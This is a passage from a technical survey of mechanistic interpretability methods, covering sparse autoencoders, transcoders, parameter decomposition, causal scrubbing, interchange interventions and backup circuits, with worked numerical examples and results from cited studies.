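A network can also produce directions that are only by-products of its computation. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer of ten neurons that together approximate x². The next layer reads one direction in this ten-dimensional space, and the other nine have no effect.

In a version with three neurons, they hold x, x − 1 and x − 2, with 0 in place of negative numbers. The next layer adds the first, twice the second and twice the third.

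| x | The three neurons | What the next layer computes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 |

The next layer uses only the direction (1, 2, 2), so adding 2 to the first neuron and subtracting 1 from the second changes the activation without changing the result. But these four activations vary most along roughly (1, 0.74, 0.33), which accounts for 95 percent of their variance and is about 36 degrees away from the direction the next layer uses.

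One commenter found that gradients solve this kind of case. The gradient of the result with respect to the neurons measures how much the result would change if each neuron changed slightly, and here it is always (1, 2, 2). Chughtai and Bushnaq agree, and this supports their claim because gradients contain information about the downstream computation. Bushnaq adds that, in their experience, training a decomposition on such measures of effect was painful and very sensitive to its settings.

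In this example we could also have read the direction from the next layer's weights. That becomes much harder in superposition, when a layer computes more functions than it has neurons. In their larger example, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each. The groups have to overlap, and a method that uses only the activations can't distinguish the one useful direction in each group from the other nine. Many of the useless directions would still respond to related inputs, so they could look meaningful to someone reading examples.

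Researchers can train dictionaries on more than one layer, or on the model's final output, so that the dictionaries learn only features that help reproduce what the model computes next. Chughtai and Bushnaq think these methods are an improvement but doubt that the standard versions are enough. If a layer only rotates the plane that contains the parabola, a dictionary trained on the activations before and after the layer could still learn one feature for each stretch of the curve, because those features also predict the rotated activations well.

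### When one list of features is not enough

Bushnaq has also questioned whether a layer needs to have a single correct list of features. For example, a layer might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits might read "elephant" to look up facts about elephants, while others might read "size", which they also use for houses and economies.

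We can write the activation as a sum of animal features or as a sum of attribute features, but adding the two sums gives twice the activation. If we halve every value to correct this, a circuit that reads only "elephant" will appear to get half its input from the elephant feature and half from the fifty attributes. If we use only one set of features, the circuits for the other set look tangled.

Some researchers reply that the attributes are then the basic units, and "elephant" is just a name for a bundle of them. Such a model couldn't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes, such as a tiny pink one with no trunk. Bushnaq accepts this limit, but holds that a direction is still special if a circuit responds specifically to it. On this view, we should find the circuits first and then see which directions they respond to.

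### Replacing layers with named features

If features capture what the later layers need, we should be able to run the model on the features instead of the activations. With a sparse autoencoder, this means replacing x with its reconstruction x̂ and running the later layers on x̂. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of this on GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. When one layer's activations were replaced, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10 percent of its training.

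Reconstruction scores can hide such losses. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) study models in which a few enormous activations put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along one direction. At 99.9 percent, an autoencoder that reconstructs this direction correctly but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains about 99.97 percent of the total. Delisle and Tan found a real autoencoder that scored 99.96 percent but left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

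There are also many ways to build the dominant direction out of sparse features, and each training run found a different one. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 features shared by two runs rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models. Some ambiguities can't be fixed this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together.

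A transcoder describes a computation instead of a state. It predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a sparse list of features in between. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In 2025, Ameisen and co-workers introduced a method for tracing these features through a language model. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram that shows, for one prompt, how strongly each feature influenced other features and the output.

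*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) measures the connection between a feature and a target by the feature's direct effect. To calculate this effect, the researchers multiply the feature's value by its direction to get its output vector, then multiply that vector by the gradient at the target. If a feature adds 3 units along a direction and the target rises by 0.5 for each unit, the connection has a strength of 1.5. The researchers keep at most the 7,500 most influential features and often prune the graph further to make it readable.

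### What the features miss

Transcoders don't reproduce the MLPs exactly, so the graph also contains error terms. An error term is the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction:

true output = contribution of the features + error term.

Suppose an MLP outputs 9 on some input and the transcoder predicts 8. Adding back the error term of 1 makes the replacement exact. On another input, the MLP outputs 16 and the transcoder predicts 13, so adding the old error term gives 14 instead of 16. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* calls the result a local replacement model because it behaves identically to the original only on the input that supplied its error terms.

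A useless transcoder that always predicted 0 would also match perfectly, with an error term of 9, so we also need to know how much the output depends on the error terms. Two activations can have the same features but different error terms. If their outputs then differ, the features are not sufficient content for mediation.

Two scores measure how much influence the features carry. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that flows through the features in the graph. The completeness score is calculated over single steps, as the share of incoming connections that start from those features, with more weight on connections that matter more to the output. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for cross-layer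 transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

We would expect this gap between the two scores if small omissions accumulate along a path. If 5 percent of the influence at each step came from error terms, only 0.95⁴, or 81 percent, would get through four steps without passing through an error term. About a fifth of the influence in these graphs passes through at least one step that no named feature explains.

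A harder test leaves out the error terms. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared models with their transcoder replacements and found that, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, both gave the same most likely next token 98.7 percent of the time. Error terms would make the replacement match the model exactly on the same input, so a figure like this supports the features only to the extent that the replacement runs without error terms. Even when the top tokens agree, the other probabilities can differ.

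*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] at once, with no error terms, and left attention unchanged. In a side-by-side comparison for 10 prompts, the new images kept the overall composition, object positions and style, and differed from the originals mainly in fine details such as textures, small objects and sharp edges. The features were therefore sufficient to describe some aspects of the output but not others.

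The result also depends on how many layers researchers replace, and which ones. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy when transcoders replaced only late MLPs. The classifier did worse when transcoders replaced the MLPs in all layers at all positions, a setup in which errors can pass from one replacement to the next. Cross-layer transcoders and ordinary ones performed about equally well.

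### Explaining the weights instead

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which contain the rules that differ between M* and the original equality circuit. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms if training writes them there. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) recounts earlier work that factored weight matrices with standard methods. Parameter decomposition instead looks for parts of the weights that the network needs on some inputs but not on others.

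*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version of parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original and selects the few that contribute most on each input. It took a lot of compute and was very sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the compute by splitting each weight matrix into simpler pieces and training a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each input. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the search to Jenga, in which players remove blocks without toppling the tower.

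Each subcomponent has a read direction and a write direction. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation and the read direction, then multiplies the write direction by the result. Different subcomponents can read overlapping directions, so one circuit can read "elephant" and another can read "size", and we don't have to choose a single list of features for the layer.

The 2026 method gives every subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. If a subcomponent's importance is 0, switching it off, wholly or partly, should not change the output, and the same must hold for any combination of unimportant subcomponents. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a value and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

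The same requirement rules out fake explanations. Suppose a matrix is just the number 2. We could invent a component of 2 for texts about cats, another 2 for texts about dogs, and a −2 that isn't needed for any text. The three add up to 2, and each animal's component gives the right result on texts about that animal. But if we leave the dog component on during a text about cats, the total is 4. Training tests random mixtures of this kind and searches for the ones that cause the largest errors.

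Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert to and from tokens, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 ended up in use, and a typical token needed 205. The table shows how well different versions of the model predict text and how much of the original model's training was needed to reach the same loss.

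| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones partly off, at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss difference of 0.13 corresponds to so much of a model's training because much of that training goes into small improvements in loss. The researchers consider these results good compared with the 10 percent for GPT-4 because they decomposed every layer rather than just one. But GPT-4 is a far larger model, and the comparison assumes that both models used their training about equally efficiently.

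The decomposition has a clear weakness, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents badly damage the output. When the researchers searched for the most damaging combination, the difference from the original output on a standard measure was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. They don't want complete robustness, because a determined search can exploit faint noise from circuits that play almost no part. They are unsure how much robustness is enough.

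Explanations of single inputs should add up to an explanation of the model. In one test, the model was given "< u , v" and assigned the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Fourteen subcomponents were enough to predict the bracket when researchers switched the others off in the expected way, but the explanation failed completely when they chose the worst mixture of the others. For the shorter text "< u", an explanation trained to withstand such mixtures needed 162 subcomponents.

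Some results do favour weights over activations. Transcoders with larger dictionaries used roughly proportionally more features, because broad features split into narrower ones. But when the researchers allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With standard training, the subcomponents also gave better predictions than transcoders at the same sparsity. That advantage disappeared when both methods trained on the same objective, although the transcoders then did worse on measures other than the one they had trained on.

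The method can also find a mechanism spread across several parts of the architecture. Like many language models, this one has an attention head that mostly attends to the previous token. The decomposition traced this behaviour to a pair of subcomponents that span all six heads in the layer. Removing the interaction between the two destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been substantial.

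As a further test, the researchers edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and they describe their example as cherry-picked. They wrote in announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the approach is more or less ready for use at scale. One difficulty raised in discussion of the paper is that the approach may struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that all run on every token.

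Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams of the connections between subcomponents are still attribution graphs. They show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the output from the graph alone. The researchers therefore consider their explanations incomplete.

We also can't learn what a subcomponent is about from its weights alone. One objection is that the same weights could be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on what the inputs stand for. In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues name subcomponents by looking at the texts that activate them, so the names again depend on what happens upstream. The automatic labels can also be wrong. They missed the role of position for two subcomponents that mostly respond to the tokens just after the start of a text.

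## Experiments that swap representations between inputs

If later layers use only the content of an activation, we can predict what happens when we replace it with the activation at the same point from another input. When the two activations have the same content, the output should not change. When their contents differ, the output should be what the simple model gives when we change only the corresponding variable.

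Suppose we run the equality circuit on the input 0, 0, 1, 0, which we call the base. Then B1 is 1, B2 is 0, and the output is 0. Another input, which we call the source, supplies the replacement representation.

| Source | Its B1, B2 and output | Output if we swap B1 only | Output if we swap B1 and B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 (no change) | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

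In both rows, the predicted output differs from the source's own output, so a swap that copied the source's whole state would fail. To pass, a swap in a trained network must transfer the result for the first pair without the result for the second.

If later layers don't use a part of the network, swapping that part between inputs never changes the output, so the part passes every test in which the two inputs have matching contents. Suppose the objects in each input are drawn at random from 100 kinds, and the content being tested is whether the first pair of objects is equal. The pair is equal only 1 percent of the time, so two random inputs have the same content in 98 percent of cases (0.99² + 0.01²), and an unused part would score 98 percent. *PLOT* avoids this problem by scoring swaps between inputs with the same content separately from swaps between inputs with different contents.

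### How causal scrubbing works

Early tests often replaced a component's activation with zeros or an average and measured how much performance dropped. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that such tests suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes. Their team at Redwood Research presents an alternative, mainly in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), that turns a hypothesis about both the components and the information they process into a set of permitted swaps of activations between inputs.

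A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph that interprets it, and a rule that matches each node of the small graph to a node of the network. In Redwood's example, the input is three numbers. Under the hypothesis, node A would represent whether the first number is above 3, node B whether the second is, and node D whether at least one of them is. The third number and another node, C, would be unimportant.

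In an ordinary run, A, B and C all compute from the same input. Causal scrubbing redraws the network as a tree in which every path to the output has its own copy of the input. If all copies are identical, the tree gives the same output as the network. An experimenter can also run A on one input and B on another to test each path separately.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

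1. Choose a reference input, such as 5, 6, 7. Its correct answer will serve to score the run. D should be true.
2. For D, choose a random input on which D should also be true, such as 1, 9, 2.
3. On that new input, A should be false and B true. For A, choose a random input whose first number is not above 3, such as 2, 8, 5. For B, choose one whose second number is above 3, such as 0, 4, 1.
4. Give C, and any other inputs that the hypothesis calls unimportant, values from random inputs without restriction.

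The network then computes D from a first number of 2 and a second number of 4. A was true for the reference input and is now false, but D should still be true and the final answer still right. Each node's content has to match only the input chosen one step downstream. The hypothesis therefore has to hold under replacements at every level at once, including combinations that no single input would produce.

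Step 4 is a resampling ablation, which replaces an activation with its value on a random input. This removes the activation's information about the original input but keeps its values within their usual range. Steps 2 and 3 test mediation by content, since they swap activations that the content map treats as the same. They test only which inputs the map groups together, so the algorithm cannot determine whether a node represents one property or another that always accompanies it in the data.

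### Brackets and repeated words

Redwood applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and no closing bracket comes before its partner. For example, "())(" has equal numbers but is not balanced.

According to the hypothesis, two attention heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening bracket, while a third head checks the nesting. Swapping these heads' outputs between inputs in the ways the hypothesis allows recovered 93 percent of the model's performance, on a scale where 100 percent is its normal loss and 0 percent is its loss with shuffled labels. Redwood Research reports that adding claims about how the first two heads get their information lowered the figure to 88 percent. Adding claims about the third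 head instead gave 84 percent, and adding both gave 72 percent. The last test combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

The contents of the three heads were therefore close to sufficient for the verdict, but the account of how the model computes them was less accurate. The scale also makes the results look better than they are. A score of 72 percent corresponded to a loss of 1.22, while a model that gave every string the same probability of being balanced could achieve a lower loss of 0.57. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis has the right content, since a version that left out the check for an opening bracket at the start still recovered 88 percent.

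The other test concerned induction, in which a model continues a repeated pattern. If "Mr. Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, a model that reads "Mrs. Durs" should predict "ley". In the standard account, a previous-token head in layer 0 adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation. An induction head in layer 1 then attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copies the token it attends to. The induction head's query should come from the current token's embedding, its keys from the previous-token head, and its values from the embeddings.

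The detailed write-up, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests this account on a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Running the induction heads on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of that 0.053 increase, measured on texts chosen because induction was likely to help.

| Information allowed into the induction heads | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
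|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of layer-0 attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full output of four layer-0 heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| A simplified version of three of those heads instead, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

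The reported rise from 35 to 86 percent is therefore correct, although the write-up's introduction gives the final figure as 89 percent. Each separate test of the standard account recovered at least half of the gap, but the joint test recovered only about a third, so the separate tests would have been misleading on their own.

Most of the improvement came from letting more information through, which makes a hypothesis easier to satisfy. Only the hypothesis in the last row is more specific than the one before it, because it adds that three heads behave as if they always attended to the current token. According to the write-up, every node in these hypotheses computes the identity, so the content a hypothesis assigns to an activation is the activation's exact value. The induction result is evidence for the part claim, which concerns which routes carry the information. Only the bracket experiment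 tested whether short descriptions were enough.

### What scrubbing can miss

Causal scrubbing needs other inputs with exactly the same content. This is a problem for continuous quantities, since two inputs rarely have the same value, and for rare combinations. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular surname at three others. Probably only one such text exists on the web, so there is nothing to swap it with.

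A false hypothesis can also score well. Suppose a model has a rule of thumb that often helps and a circuit that suppresses the rule when it would mislead. On inputs where the rule helps, the suppressing circuit only hurts performance. If we test only those inputs, scrubbing the circuit makes the rule look more powerful, which can hide the fact that other components matter too.

Independent swaps can also remove harmful noise. If two terms each have a variance of 1 and always rise and fall together, their sum has a variance of 4. When the algorithm draws them from different inputs, the variance falls to 2. If the extra variance was hurting performance, a hypothesis that ignores the correlation scores better than it should. Redwood suggests letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changes, which would expose both kinds of omission.

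Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, later wrote that the work's core contribution was its negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability. Shlegeris doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size, and would judge research on model internals by how well it helps with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that scrubbing had confirmed explanations of tiny networks, including one that does modular arithmetic. A few hand-made hypotheses about small models can't settle what is possible in general, but it is not encouraging that even these models were so hard to explain.

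### Interchange accuracy and the search for a part to swap

A more common test swaps one variable at a time. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the simple model agree after matching swaps:

accuracy = pairs on which the two outputs match / pairs tested.

For a language model, the output is usually the most likely next token. An accuracy of 1 means every tested swap had the predicted result. Unlike causal scrubbing, the test usually leaves the rest of the network as it was on the base input, so it doesn't check whether the other variables in the explanation are right.

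We also need to know which part of an activation to swap. Distributed alignment search learns this from examples. A researcher chooses a layer and a number of directions, and the search starts from an arbitrary set of perpendicular directions. For each pair, it replaces the base's values along these directions with the source's:

new activation = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

Here h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, and the columns of P are the directions. The later layers run on the new activation, and the search adjusts P, but not the network's weights, to make the output that the simple model predicts more likely. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs.

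In the small network with two tilted neurons, for example, the direction for the first bit is (0.94, −0.34). Swapping representations along this direction changes the first bit but not the other, although both neurons change.

In *PLOT*, distributed alignment search reached an accuracy of at least 0.993 on the equality task in small trained networks, whether or not the swap changed the content. It reached 0.991 for the carries in a recurrent network that adds four-bit numbers. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, which answered multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 0.922 for the position of the correct option and 0.870 for that option's letter.

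These language-model results came from activations at the last token, and trying every layer took more than eight hours. *PLOT* shortens the search by first matching each variable to layers where swaps have similar effects on the output. This cut the time to 25 minutes, and average accuracy fell only from 0.896 to 0.875.

### A strong output variable and a weaker intermediate one

A test on GPT-2 shows how much the result can depend on which variable we swap. The model completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben arrived, and Ben gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna". In an earlier analysis by Wang and co-workers, attention heads called subject-inhibition heads steer later heads, the name movers, away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the other name to the output.

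In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) swapped each variable in three versions of the model, using 200 pairs of prompts in each of three runs.

| What the experiment swapped | Unmodified GPT-2 | Pruned, not retrained | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the name movers | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Subject inhibition, which feeds the name movers | 0.645 | 0.735 | 0.930 |
| Random connections, as a control | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

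The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because the name movers write almost directly to the output, so little computation that could go wrong remains after their output is changed. The intermediate variable is a better test of a part-by-part explanation because the name movers still have to use it. In more than a third of pairs, the unmodified model did not produce the predicted answer.

A likely reason is that the name movers also receive information about the original names through connections that bypass the proposed variable. Consistent with this, accuracy rises to 0.735 after pruning, which replaces the activations passed along unimportant connections with activations from a prompt that has a different answer. But the variable also matters in the unmodified model, since swapping random connections as a control almost never produced the predicted answer.

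To get the last column, Senthil Kumar repeatedly removed the weakest connections and trained a small addition to the model to reproduce the original output through the remaining ones. In GPT-2, this left 58 of 2,041 connections and 24 attention heads, 17 of which had roles in the earlier analysis. The pruned model without retraining had 61 heads, so the difference in size may explain part of the accuracy gap.

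The retrained circuit also gives output probabilities close to GPT-2's. But it was trained to match GPT-2's outputs, not its internal activations, and it omits nine of the 26 heads in the published explanation. The 0.930 figure therefore shows that retraining can bring the intermediate content closer to being sufficient. The figure for the original GPT-2 is still 0.645.

### Learning a variable from the answers it should produce

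Distributed alignment search normally needs a complete simple algorithm to calculate the right answer after each swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that the accuracy score depends only on this algorithm's answers. Their method therefore requires the researcher to specify only the answers the variable can produce and a rule for which answer a swap should give.

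For example, a base prompt asks what colour coconuts are and labels its four options X, C, P and A. The right answer is C, the second option. The source prompt labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the right answer is D, the fourth option. After the swap, the model should answer A, the base prompt's fourth label, if the swapped part carries the position, and D if it carries the letter. The prompts use different labels because both possibilities would predict the same answer if every question used A to D.

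The method computes the target from the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives 0.70 to C, the label in the second position, and 0.05 to each of the other three labels. Dividing by the total of 0.85 gives about 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. Training searches for a small set of directions that transfers this distribution over positions from source to base. Because no answer key is needed, training can also use questions that the model gets wrong.

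On a standard benchmark, the method performed about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. On science questions, it tracked the model's own answers more closely than directions trained on the correct answers did, which is an advantage if we want to explain the model instead of the task. A version also trained for control produced the requested answer in 94.8 percent of held-out requests, without a source prompt.

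The declaration is also a weaker hypothesis than a full algorithm. It specifies how changing the variable should change the answer, but not how the model computes the variable from the question or which later steps use it. Muratore and Mathis can therefore study a variable before they have an algorithm for the task, but they learn less from a successful swap about the steps that compute and use the variable. Because training favors directions that change the answer, it may also find some that the model doesn't normally use for this purpose.

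### When a swap opens an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and only the first differs between the two inputs. The next layer reads only the second, so the pathway through it is dormant. Let the activation be (1, 0) on the source input and (−1, 0) on the base input.

Copying the whole source activation has no effect, because the second coordinate stays at 0. But suppose we swap only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's value along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. The new activation is

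(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value that neither input produces. The diagonal carries information about the input through the first coordinate, which the next layer ignores, and affects the output through the second, which normally stays constant. The model may therefore behave as if we had changed the right variable, even though that variable wasn't affecting the output through this part of the model.

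This can happen in many ways in the inner layer of an MLP. That layer is often four times as wide as the residual stream it writes to, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can change without affecting the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one such layer that seemed to represent the names' positions in the sentence-completion task, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. They found similar effects in factual recall. Their argument implies that editing a fact can succeed in a layer that doesn't store it.

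They think swapping directions can still be useful. In the same task, they found a direction that did represent the position information, and they supported this finding with further experiments on how the model uses that direction. They also argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than swaps inside an MLP.

Wu and co-workers dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation and hold that such effects can still be meaningful. The same swap can be described equivalently using two directions that both carry the variable and whose effects cancel. A part can have more effect than the whole even when it is a real variable. In the equality circuit, for example, changing B1 alone reverses the output, while changing B1 and B2 together can leave it unchanged. Makelov and colleagues accept that cancelling pairs are possible, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between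 two communicating components should contain one. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much evidence of normal use we should require once a swap has worked.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) when such an excess occurs. For small changes, the effect on the output is approximately w · Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w measures the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. If we split Δ into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. The effect of one part therefore exceeds the effect of the whole exactly when the rest of Δ moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example, if the output equals the second coordinate, the part along the diagonal contributes 1 and the part perpendicular to it contributes −1, so the total effect is 0.

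They found that the usual training objective favours directions that exaggerate the effect of changing the input, because it keeps rewarding a larger effect. The input can affect the answer only through the vector at the last position after the final layer, so copying that whole vector has exactly the same effect as changing the input. But in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying only its component along one learned direction moved the answer to a question about a film review three times as far as copying the whole vector. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

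Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the search to match the effect of changing the input instead of maximizing the probability of the new answer. At most of the places they tested inside the networks, swapping along directions trained in the usual way had more effect than swapping the whole activation, which at some of these places had no significant effect. Accuracy can hide this because it counts an answer as correct whether it only just changes or changes with far too much confidence. A useful check is therefore to swap the whole activation at the same place and report both effects.

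### When the content map can fit anything

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, which are linear. But a network might encode a variable along a curve, as in the activations that followed the mean of a list of numbers. A more flexible map would then seem appropriate. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, considers maps that can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. We apply the map, swap some of the resulting variables between inputs, reverse the map, and run the later layers.

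This is the setting of the theorem that any network fits any algorithm for its task. The theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs give different activations, which is almost always true in standard transformers, and that the later layers can produce every output from some activation. These assumptions suggest how the map can produce the fit. It can identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and select an activation from which the later layers produce that output. The map would then be doing the computation that the experiment appears to find in the network.

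This is also possible in practice. With flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on the sentence-completion task that Senthil Kumar used. Random networks reached more than 80 percent on the equality task. The method could also match the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the sentence-completion task.

Muratore and Mathis respond by allowing only linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. This restriction makes a successful swap more informative, but it assumes that the network represents its variables linearly. A failed swap could then mean either that the variable isn't there or that the network encodes it nonlinearly. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a remark by Sutter and co-workers that even a linear map can sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map has learned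 part of the task.

Geiger and colleagues prefer the standard of predicting behaviour on new inputs. It is harder to meet than accuracy on pairs that resemble the training pairs, but it depends on which new inputs we try. Several explanations may predict the result of every swap we have made and still disagree about the next one. *Position* compares the problem to telling a magnetized iron filing from an ordinary one, which requires a magnet because the two look and weigh the same.

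Comparing trained and untrained networks gives some further guidance. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* found that as language models trained, simpler maps became enough for perfect accuracy. So a variable that the network has learned to represent differs from one that the map has constructed, even if both reach 100 percent accuracy. But the paper finds no principled way to decide how much complexity in a map a given gain in accuracy justifies.

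## Experiments that remove a mediator and look for other routes

If a swap changes the output as predicted, later layers use the swapped part. Removing the part can reveal whether the model may also get the same information another way. Suppose that in an equality circuit, B1 sends C +1 for "equal" and −1 for "unequal", and C uses that value. If B1 sends 0, C instead compares A1 and A2 directly. Swapping B1 between inputs always has the predicted effect, because B1 is +1 or −1 on every input. But when we set B1 to 0, the output is still right, so the information must have reached C by the other route.

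No input makes B1 equal to 0. If we count only activations that occur, B1 and B2 together still mediate completely, and the backup does nothing in ordinary runs. An explanation of ordinary behaviour can leave the backup out, but someone who wants to switch the behaviour off by removing B1 has to know about the backup. If B1 were instead removed by resampling ablation, C would receive the value of B1 from a random input, which is wrong half of the time, and would use that value instead of the backup.

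### When another part takes over

GPT-2 has backups of this kind. In the sentence-completion task with Anna and Ben, Wang and co-workers removed the name movers, the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, and found that other heads began copying it instead. In 2023, McGrath and co-workers reported that removing a whole layer can make later layers compensate. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

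Backups make a part look less important than it is. Suppose a main head adds 5 to the score of the right name, and a backup adds 4 only when the main head is inactive. Removing the main head lowers the score only from 5 to 4. If we hold the backup at 0, its value in the ordinary run, removing the main head lowers the score from 5 to 0.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) build a search method on this idea. They take a prompt a and an alternative prompt a′ with a different answer. M is the set of parts to test, W is a set of downstream parts to hold fixed, and Y is the model's output score. The effect of M is

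Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a)).

The parts in M take their values from the alternative prompt, which removes their information about the original prompt. The parts in W keep their original values, so they can't compensate, and everything else recomputes. When nothing was held fixed, GPT-2's backup heads seemed to matter more than the main name movers, with effects of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name movers. Averaging over many choices of W reversed the order, with effects of 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

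Nobody can test every possible M and W in a large model. The search therefore gives each attention head a score, samples sets of heads with a preference for high scores, measures each set's effect, and adjusts the scores. The sets start large so that a head and its backup can be removed together, then shrink to distinguish the effects of individual heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared this search with exact tests of one head at a time, on five tasks in three models. With one setting per model, the search was only slightly better. Its circuits scored 0.65 for how much their removal damaged the task, compared with 0.64 for the exact tests. After subtracting the damage to other tasks, the scores were 0.48 and 0.47. Choosing the best setting for each task raised the search's score from 0.48 to 0.54, but the researchers chose those settings using the same scores they report.

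Starting with large sets improved the damage scores in all three models. Holding downstream heads fixed was less reliable. When the researchers fixed all eligible heads, every score fell in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, while in Qwen3-1.7B the damage became more specific to the task but smaller. One possible reason is that a fixed head also blocks any ordinary effect passing through it. Removing a part while holding later heads fixed therefore estimates what the part contributes when nothing takes its place, whereas removal alone tests whether the model can still do the task without it.

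Because other heads can act as backups, a set of heads can be enough to produce the right answer even though removing it changes little.

### A workspace with a deliberate bypass

In most trained models, nobody knows all the routes in advance, so He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built small language models in which they could list every one. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both. The modules exchange messages only through a shared channel called a workspace. This design comes from a theory of consciousness in which specialized processes broadcast information to one another.

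Four such models answered 98 percent of these two-part questions correctly. Switching the workspace off lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points, which shows that they depend on it, but the size of the drop overstates how much information the workspace carried. Without it, the models got 21 to 27 percent right, while the best possible predictor using only the answering module's own records would have got 46 to 53 percent. Much of the drop therefore came from how the models had learned to rely on the workspace.

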